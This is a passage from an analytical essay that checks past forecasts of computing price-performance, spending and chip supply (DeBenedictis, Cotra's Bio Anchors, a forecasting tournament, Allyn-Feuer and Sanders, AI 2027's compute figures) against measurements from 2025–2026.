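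His 2005 ceiling was too low as a forecast of what $100 million could buy. He put the limit for a $100 million machine made of microprocessors at 200 petaFLOP/s, but at the contract price, $100 million worth of El Capitan would run HPL at about 300 petaFLOP/s. El Capitan is still within his limit on efficiency, because 2 megawatts of it deliver only 122 petaFLOP/s.

AI hardware gives a similar result. Epoch AI puts the price of a 700-watt H100 at $26,000 in 2025, or $37 per watt. DeBenedictis's $133 also covers the rest of the machine. A server with eight H100s costs $250,000 to $320,000, or $45 to $57 per watt of GPU power, according to a price guide that IntuitionLabs compiled from secondary sources. Networking, buildings and power equipment add to this. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, so the model data centre costs about $83 per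 watt of GPU power.

That 40% is close to Red Storm's 37.5%, although DeBenedictis left out air conditioning and Epoch AI includes cooling. On this measure, $100 million buys 1.2 megawatts of power for the chips instead of 750 kilowatts, so he was wrong by a factor of 1.6. That is a good result for a ratio taken from a single machine.

Price per watt has been even steadier for individual chips. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia rates the P100 at 300 watts and the GB300 at up to 1,400, so power rose 4.7-fold and price per watt rose by less than a fifth. For whole systems, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the power needs and hardware costs of the leading machines both roughly doubled every year. Price and power probably rise together because both grow with the amount of silicon.

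Dollars per watt varied by less than a factor of five across the four systems in the table, while FP64 speed per watt rose about 3,000-fold between Red Storm and El Capitan. Converting between watts and dollars is therefore one of the safer steps in DeBenedictis's estimate, even though he justified it with one data point.

His assumption about budgets was much less accurate. He thought the money available for a computer depended on the importance of the problem and hardly changed over time. He put it at $1 million for a university department, $100 million for big science and $10 billion for a major international programme, such as a space station component. El Capitan cost six times his figure for big science, and the model AI data centre costs nearly four times his figure for an international programme.

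DeBenedictis made the same mistake in 2014, when Muehlhauser asked him about the world's total computing capacity in 2030. He multiplied an existing estimate of capacity by 25, his forecast gain in energy efficiency, because he did not expect computers' total power consumption to rise much. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Forecasts of the amount of computing depend far more on how much people will spend than on how many watts they get per dollar.

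### The forecasts for 2030

Muehlhauser also asked DeBenedictis how many FLOP/s per dollar top supercomputers would deliver in 2030. DeBenedictis started from Titan, which cost $97 million and ran HPL at 17.5 petaFLOP/s, or 181 megaFLOP/s per dollar. He then multiplied this figure by the improvements he expected.

| Step | Multiply by | His reasoning | GigaFLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | start | HPL speed and purchase price | 0.181 |
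| Energy per logic operation falls from 50,000 to 10,000 kT | 5 | Lower supply voltage | 0.9 |
| It falls again, to 2,000 kT | 5 | A new approach between 2025 and 2030 | 4.5 |
| Stacked chips | 1 | Shorter wires, but programs struggle to use the extra parallelism | 4.5 |
| Better architecture | 4 | Calculations happen closer to the data | 18 |
| Specialisation for AI | 10 | Special data types or new devices | 181 |

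The final factor of 10 is implied, since he suggested only that AI machines "might see 1000x or more" over Titan. For ordinary supercomputers he expected a factor of 100, a tenth of what ten doublings would give.

He thought lower voltage could give a tenfold saving but counted on only half of that, because of "other issues". He did not commit to a technology for the next factor of five, though he thought circuits that recover their signal energy were a good possibility. The energy would stop falling at 2,000 kT because reducing it further would cost more in manufacturing than it saved in electricity.

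All these factors are his own judgement. Muehlhauser had invited him to give 70% confidence intervals, but he gave single numbers. When he turned a 25-fold gain in performance per watt into a 25-fold gain in performance per dollar, he also implicitly assumed, as he had in 2005, that dollars per watt would stay constant.

The assumption was too optimistic this time. El Capitan has about 31 times Titan's peak speed per watt but only 17 times its HPL speed per dollar, because the price of a supercomputer per watt of power nearly doubled between the two. Even so, most of the efficiency gain translated into more speed per dollar.

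DeBenedictis warned that the answer would be "all over the place" because it depends on the application. He expected programs limited by memory to run at least ten times slower, for the same money, than programs limited by arithmetic. The gap is much larger on El Capitan, whose HPCG score works out at 29 megaFLOP/s per dollar, about a hundredth of its HPL figure and well below Titan's 2012 HPL figure.

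### The score depends on the format

Scoring the AI forecast requires prices for recent accelerators. Epoch AI measures performance as US export controls do, by multiplying peak speed by bit length. At $26,000, an H100 provides about 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar, and the GB200 provides 1.76 times as much. For chips that support the format at full rate, dividing these figures by 16 gives FP16 operations per second per dollar, and dividing by 4 gives the FP4 equivalent.

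| Hardware | Format | GigaFLOP/s per dollar (arithmetic) | Forecast for 2030 | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, HPL | FP64 | 3.0 | 18 | 17% |
| H100, peak | FP64 | 2.6 | 18 | 14% |
| El Capitan, HPL-MxP | Mixed | 28 | 18 | 155% |
| H100, peak | FP16 | 38 | 181 | 21% |
| GB200, peak | FP16 | 67 | 181 | 37% |
| Google TPU v6e, peak | FP16 | 225 | 181 | 124% |
| GB200, peak | FP4 | 268 | 181 | 148% |
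| GB300, peak | FP4 | 354 | 181 | 196% |

Supercomputers' FP64 price-performance would have to improve about sixfold in about four years to reach the level DeBenedictis forecast for 2030. That looks unlikely now that chipmakers are removing FP64 circuitry. IntuitionLabs prices a rack of 72 GB300s at $3 million to $6.5 million, or at least $42,000 per chip. At $42,000, the B300's FP64 speed of 1.3 teraFLOP/s comes to 31 megaFLOP/s per dollar, about a sixth of what Titan's buyers got.

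The HPL-MxP result complicates this verdict because TOP500 says mixed-format calculations can match the accuracy of FP64. For a laboratory that mainly solves dense systems of equations, El Capitan has therefore already beaten the 2030 forecast. Programs that can't use this method don't benefit.

In FP16, Nvidia's customers get between a fifth and two-fifths of the forecast performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e already exceeds the forecast, but only because Epoch AI uses the amount Google pays its manufacturing partners, not a market price. Amazon's Trainium2, priced in the same way, reaches about 167 gigaFLOP/s per dollar, just short of the forecast.

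In FP4, Nvidia's chips passed the forecast by 2025, five years early. The table overstates the margin because it uses the price of the chip alone, whereas Titan's price covered the whole machine. A GB300 peaks at about 15 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4, so a complete rack delivers between 166 and 360 gigaFLOP/s per dollar across IntuitionLabs's price range, falling just short of the forecast at the highest price.

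The AI rows also use peak speeds, while the Titan baseline is a measured result. Meta's training run got 396 teraFLOP/s from each H100. At that speed, a $26,000 chip provides 15 gigaFLOP/s per dollar in FP16, which is 8% of the forecast.

There is a reasonable case for counting FP4. DeBenedictis suggested that an AI machine could be "like a GPU with special data types and data layout", a good description of what Nvidia now sells. He contrasted the 64-bit precision of supercomputers with the slow, local and imprecise work of synapses, so he clearly did not expect AI to use FP64. But an FP4 operation is much less work than an FP64 one. Under the square rule, changing from FP64 to FP4 gives a factor of 256 without any improvement in transistors, so most of his 1,000-fold gain could come from easier arithmetic.

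### Why electricity hardly affects the price

DeBenedictis thought in 2014 that powering a computer over its lifetime cost about as much as buying it, so he expected energy to determine the price of computing. He argued that only a more efficient transistor would then provide much more computing for the money, because even if chips became cheaper, the electricity bill would limit how much people could use them.

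That parity did not hold for the large machines in this comparison. The Next Platform uses a rule of thumb of $1 per watt per year, or about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, so five years of electricity costs $5 per watt. Red Storm cost $50 per watt, so five years of electricity would cost a tenth of its purchase price. The share is about 46% for Titan and 25% for El Capitan.

Electricity for AI chips also costs a tenth as much as the chips themselves, based on the 2023 figures from Ho and colleagues. A $30,000 H100 running at full power for five years would use $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

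The share has not changed much since. The H100's price fell to $26,000 in 2025. Its electricity cost should also include power for the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to estimate facility power, which gives 1,750 watts per H100. At 71% average use and 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $4,500 over five years. One-eighth of a complete server costs $31,000 to $40,000, so electricity adds 11% to 15% to the hardware cost.

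A newer data centre spends an even smaller share on electricity. Epoch AI models the annual cost of a gigawatt of GB200 systems, including the cost of capital:

- The average draw is 1 gigawatt × 71% × 1.14, or about 810 megawatts.
- Over a year, this adds up to 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours.
- At 8.34 cents each, the electricity costs about $590 million.
- The total annual cost is $8.5 billion, so electricity makes up 7%.

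Servers account for 60% of the total annual cost, and their assumed lifetime affects that total more than the price of electricity does. If the computing equipment lasts only three years, the total rises to about $13 billion a year, whereas doubling the electricity price would add $590 million.

A chip that used no electricity but cost the same would cut the direct annual cost by only 7%. Efficient chips also save money indirectly, because a data centre that draws less power needs less cooling and fewer transformers.

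The energy ceiling is even further away. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay for about 10²² FP16 operations. A dollar's worth of H100, running at peak speed for five years, performs about 6 × 10¹⁸. Hardware would have to become about 1,700 times cheaper per operation before electricity at that limit cost as much as the chips.

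### Margins and memory

Much of an accelerator's price is the designer's markup over manufacturing cost. gentic.news reports an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's B200 costs $5,700 to $7,300 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000, a gross margin of about 82%. Nvidia's actual profit is smaller because that margin doesn't account for spending on research, software and sales.

Energy looks far more important when compared with the manufacturing cost. Nvidia rates the B200 at 1,000 watts. Under the assumptions of Ho and colleagues, powering it for five years costs about $4,400, or about two-thirds of what the chip costs to make. They noted in 2023 that power costs were becoming comparable to manufacturing costs before markups. If competition forced Nvidia to sell near cost, customers would get about five times as much hardware for their money, and electricity would become a major expense almost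 immediately.

A forecaster who works only from physics would miss such a change in either direction. Large buyers that design their own chips already avoid part of the markup. By the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI's figures exclude the margin that an outside customer would pay Google or Amazon to rent their chips.

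Memory makes up most of the cost of manufacturing AI chips. Its share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the share spent on logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%. The four largest designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before, and Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the increase to memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the H200.

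DeBenedictis's energy forecast was about logic, though he said better transistors could also improve memory. Halving the cost of logic dies would now save a manufacturer only about 7% on components, which for the B200 would be little more than 1% of the sale price. Changes in memory prices and margins can therefore raise or lower the cost of computing by far more than several years of progress in logic.

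### The measured trend

The most recent measurements of price-performance come from Epoch AI, which tracks sales of 24 accelerators. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divides the total by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still showed this rate in November 2026.

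Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The estimated rate therefore depends on where in a product cycle the series begins and ends. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

A longer comparison supports the higher figure. The GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, which is nine years older, and this also works out to 49% a year. But Epoch AI's measure counts an FP4 operation as a quarter of an FP16 operation, while the circuitry it needs is considerably less than a quarter of the size. Designers can therefore score higher on this measure by adding support for shorter numbers, without making better transistors.

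*Trends in AI Supercomputers* implies that performance per dollar grew more slowly for complete systems, at about 26% a year. The performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year. The study appeared in April 2025, before most of the gain from Blackwell, and its costs include more than the chips.

Peak performance per dollar can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which peak speed doesn't measure.

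FP16 price-performance would reach DeBenedictis's 181 gigaFLOP/s per dollar around the middle of 2028 if it grew by 49% a year from the GB200's level, but Nvidia's newest chips do not support that extrapolation. The B300 costs $42,000 and has a dense FP16 peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, slightly below the GB200's 2,500. It therefore provides about 54 gigaFLOP/s per dollar, compared with the GB200's 67.

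## Hardware estimates inside forecasts of AI

Many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability start with an estimate of how much computing its developers will have. Forecasters multiply the number of operations a dollar buys by expected spending, then compare the result with the number of operations they think the AI will need. They can misjudge chip performance, the number of chips, spending, or the amount of computing the AI will need. Several well-known forecasts are now old enough to check for each of these errors.

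### Cotra's price of computing

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a draft report that became known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI, roughly one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her estimates, based on comparisons with the human brain, a human childhood and the whole of evolution, ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰. She then forecast when a developer could afford enough operations, with a median date of 2050.

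For the price, Cotra took Nvidia's V100, which rented for about $1 an hour, and assumed that developers would get a third of its peak speed. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, collects these assumptions and Cotra's later corrections to them. The V100 peaks at 125 teraFLOP/s in FP16, so her assumptions imply the following:

- At peak, a dollar buys 125 × 10¹² × 3,600 = 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.
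- A third of that, or 1.5 × 10¹⁷, is useful work in 2020.
- If the price halves every 2.5 years, as she assumed, a dollar buys 6 × 10¹⁷ in 2025.
- After 50 years and 20 halvings, when she expected the price to stop falling, it buys about 1.6 × 10²³.

In 2022 Cotra corrected the starting figure for three reasons. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was two to three times as powerful as the V100. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used. Developers had learned to get about half of peak speed instead of a third. These corrections multiply the 2020 figure by between 6 and 13.5, which raises the 2025 forecast to between 3.6 × 10¹⁸ and 8.1 × 10¹⁸. Her revised forecast was 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

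At the rate of progress she assumed, a sixfold error in the starting figure equals six and a half years of progress, and a 13.5-fold error equals more than nine. Two of the three corrections did not require predicting technology, and she could have made them in 2020 by asking a large buyer which chip it used and what it paid.

Cotra's revised forecast was right to within a factor of two, while her original assumptions would have given a figure too low by a factor of three to nine. An H100 bought for $26,000 in 2025 and run for five years at half its FP16 peak does about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, and a GB200 does about 5 × 10¹⁸. Including the cost of the rest of the server and the electricity lowers the H100's figure to about 2 × 10¹⁸.

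Cotra's long-run cap is much harder to defend. At Ho and colleagues' ceiling on CMOS efficiency, a dollar of electricity buys about 10²² FP16 operations. The cap is about 15 times higher, so developers could not reach it even if the chips were free. They would need much cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer. Cotra allowed for new technologies, including optical computing and reversible logic, but wrote that the forecast felt solid only until about 2040. Her revised figures for that year give 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations per dollar, well below the CMOS ceiling.

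She acknowledged that she had done little work on this part of the report and had not read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts or interviewed a hardware expert. She called the price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her numbers.

### Objections to the draft

Critics of the draft mostly thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic. The main complaint about hardware in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* is that prices had recently been halving every three to four years, not every 2.5 years as Cotra forecast. One analysis had found a halving time of 3.5 years for the previous decade. Over 50 years, that rate gives a 20,000-fold improvement, compared with a millionfold improvement at Cotra's rate.

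Cotra chose the faster rate because that trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change of technology. She agreed that the recent slow trend was probably more informative than older data and probably reflected diminishing returns, but she did not want to extend ten slow years over several decades. A technical adviser had also told her that the A100 was a big enough advance on the V100 to suggest a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years.

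The critic thought the second reason weak and the third particularly weak, and gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. The other main objection was that Cotra had used single numbers for the price trend, spending and progress in algorithms. The final distribution of dates therefore left out her uncertainty about these and looked more precise than it should have.

A commenter who works in the chip industry added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, spent $17 billion on a factory that opened in 2020, when the world's annual output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost a full year of world output by about 2080. Another reader answered that each factory also produces more, so the cost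 per chip need not rise. The commenter replied that factories already operate at their most economical size, and that a company that can't afford a whole factory can't build a small fraction of one instead.

So far, performance per dollar has improved faster than either Cotra or her critic expected. Epoch AI measured a doubling every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025, compared with Cotra's estimate of 2.5 years and her critic's three to four. The critic had used the slowdown in supercomputers as a guide to what AI projects could expect. FP64 supercomputers did slow down, but AI chips stopped following their trend. Another commenter had suggested that specialised chips, better networks and lower precision would let AI computing beat the general trend for perhaps ten years, though not permanently.

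Cotra had allowed for some of this, expecting a one-off gain of about 2x from 8-bit numbers and another of about 3x from chips that devote less to moving data and more to arithmetic. Chipmakers have gone beyond 8-bit numbers to 4-bit ones. The second gain is less evident, since memory has taken a growing share of the component spending on AI chips.

### The tournament's forecasts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on various global risks. Some of the tournament's questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs for Hadshar to compare the two. About 30 superforecasters answered each of these questions.

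| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 2 to 5 × 10¹⁸ in 2025, FP16 at half of peak (arithmetic) |
| Price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years, 2023–2025 |
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Above $35 million by 2023 |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | Too early to score |

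Cotra's revised forecast reaches 3.9 × 10²¹ operations per dollar by 2050, almost 70 times the superforecasters' forecast of 5.7 × 10¹⁹.

The superforecasters' estimate of operations per dollar looks too low by a factor of at least three, and Hadshar had already judged in 2023 that the true value lay outside their 90% interval. The comparison is a little unfair to them because the question asked for the lowest price of a gigaFLOP/s on a widely used processor, at the retail price on release, so they had no reason to allow for bulk discounts. The wording Hadshar quotes also doesn't specify a number format. An H100 running in FP64 at full speed for five years does only about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, so by that measure their estimate would be too high.

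Some participants also used outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in 2024 than it already did in 2022. Cotra made the same mistake with the V100. These errors about current prices threw the forecasts off by more than errors about the rate of progress could have in two or three years.

The error on spending was larger and less excusable. Forecasters who gave low figures multiplied the cost of current training runs by a modest factor. They argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, that large companies were cutting budgets, and that some recent spending had been for status. Those who gave higher figures asked what a rich company or a national project could afford. Cotra likewise supposed that by 2040 a company would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project, including about $100 billion on computing for the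 final training run, and worked back from there.

Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in 2024 shows how quickly the low forecasts became outdated. At 40% utilisation, the run needed about 27 million H100-hours, which would cost $67 million at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Extending the superforecasters' median to 2050 gives about $300 million for the world's largest run. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

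It is less clear whether any developer spent the $1 billion that Cotra forecast for a single training run by 2025, because developers rarely publish their costs. She became less confident in that forecast in 2022, after technology shares fell. OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on computing in mid-2025, so a $1 billion run would have taken about 8% of its annual computing budget.

The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress as well as spending. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the first 38 resolved questions, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks. Experts in the field had given 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

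### How much the hardware error mattered

Cotra's date looks too late to many people who follow AI, but her hardware estimates are a small part of the reason. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares her inputs and those of Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, with measurements by Epoch AI. Both forecasters came close on spending and on operations per dollar, but they were badly wrong about algorithms. They expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured rate was about three times.

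Overall, the two forecasters expected "effective compute" (the operations available for training, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Excluding gains from algorithms, they forecast that physical computing would grow about 2.8-fold a year, and it grew 3.6-fold. Over five years, the errors compound to a factor of 3.7 for physical computing and about 65 for algorithms. Part of the error on physical computing arose because developers lengthened their training runs, and neither forecaster had modelled run length.

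The gap depends on who calculates it. *Takeoff speeds update* gives growth of about 12-fold a year, against about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. With either figure, a perfect hardware forecast would have moved Cotra's dates much less than a better estimate of how quickly algorithms would reduce the demand for computing would have.

### A 16% chance of cheap inference

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most detailed pessimistic case. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI and had written his doctorate on possible replacements for the transistor. They asked whether AI could do nearly all valuable human work by 2043 at no more than about $25 an hour. They broke this question into ten steps, and the one that depends on hardware is whether running such an AI would become cheap enough.

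The estimate starts with an H100, whose highest advertised speed is about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when using low-precision numbers and skipping zeros. It assumes that a quarter of that speed is useful. The lowest rental price in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour, but the estimate assumes very large customers would pay $2.50. That gives 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each dollar per hour.

Next they estimated how much performance per dollar would improve. It had risen about 2.1-fold in the three years from the A100 to the H100, or 27% a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure of 26% a year for graphics processors from 2006 to 2021. They allowed 15 years of improvement, leaving five years to manufacture the resulting chips in quantity, and got a 38-fold gain.

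To judge whether this rate could last, they split the H100's gain in speed over the A100 into three parts:

- Transistor density rose by about 50%. TSMC's planned gains were only 30% and then 10% for its next two major processes, after gains of 74% to 88% for the previous ones.
- Clock speed rose by about 40%, which they thought very unlikely to continue.
- Operations per transistor per clock cycle rose by about 50%, and here they saw the most room for progress.

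The third gain alone, repeated every three years, would give about a sevenfold improvement in 15 years. The price per transistor had not fallen between the two chips. However, they thought the chip industry might invest on an unprecedented scale if it expected such an AI. They settled on a 50% chance of a tenfold improvement, 40% of a hundredfold one, 8% of a larger one and 2% of none.

They gave almost no weight to the possibility of a new kind of computer. Six major advances in chipmaking had taken between 12 and 40 years to go from first prototype to mass production; the tri-gate transistor, a relative of the FinFET, took about 24. They reasoned that anything that could matter by 2043 should already exist in a laboratory, and they saw nothing there close to replacing the transistor.

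Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried more about electricity than the price of chips. They estimated that the human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. An AI that needed the higher number would require a million H100s, and their electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for chips is 207 times the H100's efficiency. At that limit, the electricity would still cost about $480 an hour, or $48 if the AI needed only 10²⁰ operations per second. If an AI needs as much computing as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a brain does, it can't run cheaply on ordinary transistors, however little the chips cost.

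The 16% comes from combining the hardware odds with odds on how much computing the AI needs. They spread the need evenly over ten bands, each an order of magnitude apart, from 10¹⁶ or less to 10²⁵ or more operations per second. A tenfold improvement in hardware brings only the lowest band below $25 an hour, a hundredfold improvement brings two, and so on:

0.5 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.06 × 30% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 16%.

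Each hardware outcome also has a band that comes out at exactly $25, which the result excludes. Including these bands would raise the result to 26%.

The hardware forecast also has little effect on the result here. Replacing all the hardware odds with a certain hundredfold improvement gives 20%, and a certain thousandfold improvement gives 30%. Most of the pessimism comes from the estimate of how much computing the AI needs, and the experts disagree far more about that. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and used 10¹⁶ in several calculations. Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, found a range from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the top of that range because they think that a single neuron is about a thousand times as complex as Cotra assumed, and that neurons compute all the time, not only when they fire. An AI that needed 10¹⁶ operations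 per second would have cost $25 an hour on their 2023 hardware, without any further progress.

Their starting figure of 10¹⁵ useful operations per second is also generous. It equals the H100's entire dense peak in FP16, or about half its peak in FP8, but chips running trained models often reach a tenth of peak or less. If the true starting figure is ten times lower, the 16% falls to about 6%. Hardware improving at their rate would take almost ten years to make up that difference.

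Their rate of improvement, 27% a year, has held up well for FP16. At $30,000 in 2023, an H100 gave 33 gigaFLOP/s per dollar at its dense peak. By late 2025 the B300 gave about 54 and the GB200 about 67, which is 1.6 to 2.0 times as much. Two and a half years at 27% should give 1.8 times. Epoch AI's wider measure, which also counts gains from shorter formats, has grown by 49% a year. Over 15 years, that rate would give an almost 400-fold improvement, well above the "no more than ~2 orders of magnitude" that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. But designers have already gone from 16 bits to 4, and they can't make reductions of that size many more times.

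### Counting chips for AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its hardware numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which uses the quantity of chips instead of a price. It counts all the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, based on the measure used in US export controls.

He expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. He got this rate by multiplying two factors.

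The first was chip efficiency, which Dean expected to grow 1.35-fold a year. He expected Nvidia's Rubin processor to deliver six times the H100's FP16 speed. Using more silicon would account for a factor of about 2.4, leaving a 2.5-fold gain in speed per unit of area over three years. This matched Epoch AI's historical trend.

The second was the area of silicon produced, at 1.65-fold a year. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so Dean did not expect a shortage of silicon before 2028. He instead based his estimate on the packaging that joins processors to memory and on the stacked memory itself. He expected output of both to double each year, because it had recently grown even faster, and then divided by 1.2 because newer products are harder to make. The result was close to suppliers' plans to expand both by about 1.6-fold a year.

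| | Dean's forecast | Measured or reported |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | More than 15 million |
| Annual growth | 2.25-fold | 3.3-fold since 2022; 2.5-fold for new chips since 2024 |
| Power for all AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
| Power for the leading company, end of 2027 | 10 GW | OpenAI plans "low double-digit" GW |

The figure for the stock comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released on 8 January 2026, before Nvidia and the other chipmakers had reported their sales for the last months of 2025. The figure also leaves out some chips, because Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, and omits smaller designers. The true stock at the end of 2025 was therefore probably closer to Dean's 18 million than the table suggests.

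Growth since then has stayed close to his forecast. According to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which is entirely above Dean's 2.25. But that average includes an exceptional surge in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the stock would grow from 15 million to about 38 million at the end of 2026 and 94 million a year later, compared with Dean's forecasts of 40 million and 100 million.

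Dean probably underestimated how many chips people would buy. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, so 2.5-fold annual growth in total computing power implies that spending rose by about 70% a year. Suppliers were able to expand quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips are also faster, the computing power it shipped doubled in three months, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Dean had expected the whole industry to produce 25 million in the year, so Broadcom alone shipped almost a third of the quarterly average he forecast.

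Dean's clearest error was his estimate of power use. He allowed 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025 for the whole data centre, barely more than Nvidia's 700-watt rating for the H100 alone. Newer chips do more per watt, but cooling, networks and other equipment more than use up the saving. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power for the measured stock at more than 10 gigawatts, about what 15 million H100s would draw on their own. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 presumably includes the rest of the data centre. On that basis, Dean's figure was too low by a factor of two.

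This affects how to interpret his forecast for the leading company, which he assumed for illustration would be OpenAI. He expected it to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and draw about 10 gigawatts. OpenAI's internal plan is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025, which seems to confirm the forecast. But if each H100-equivalent draws twice the power he allowed for 2027, 12 gigawatts would run only about 11 million of them.

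He was right about the direction of change, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing capacity faster than the industry as a whole. He expected the leading company's capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, and OpenAI's grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

### Do longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in AI developers' computing power was likely to slow soon. A developer can rent $30 million worth of graphics processors almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months, and building a data centre for $3 billion takes one to two years. Investments of $10 billion to $30 billion may need new power plants, which take two to three years, and a $300 billion investment would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in investment therefore adds about a year between the decision to build and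 the finished product.

The delay matters because investors don't know what the computing will earn. They are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they fund a smaller step and wait for the results before deciding on the next. As each step takes longer to complete, each decision comes later, and the delays add up. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing, and its spending had grown about 2.2-fold in a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

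The argument has weak points, most of which Epoch AI acknowledged. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and can build large sites in phases. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the essay gives the added delay per tenfold increase as about a year in one place and eight months in another, with four months as a plausible value. Epoch AI also expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could give them a larger share of their chips.

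OpenAI's spending growth instead sped up in 2026, from 2.2-fold to threefold, based on the $50 billion that Brockman described. Either its investors paid for the next expansion without waiting for returns on the last one, or they were satisfied with early signs such as rising revenue. Spending is already above the level at which Epoch AI expected chip factories to need major upgrades.

Capacity supports the argument more than spending does. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Industry sales of new computing have also grown more slowly since 2024 than during the 2023 surge. Neither slowdown proves that lead times are the cause, because growth usually slows after a surge and OpenAI's figure is still a plan.

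The years after 2027 will be a better test. Dean, who was much more optimistic about the near term, expected growth in chip production to fall then from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. By that point, AI chips would take up enough of TSMC's advanced production lines for silicon to run short. With chip efficiency still improving 1.35-fold a year, new computing would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of the current 2.5-fold.

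## Whether multiplying expert adjustments gives a sound forecast

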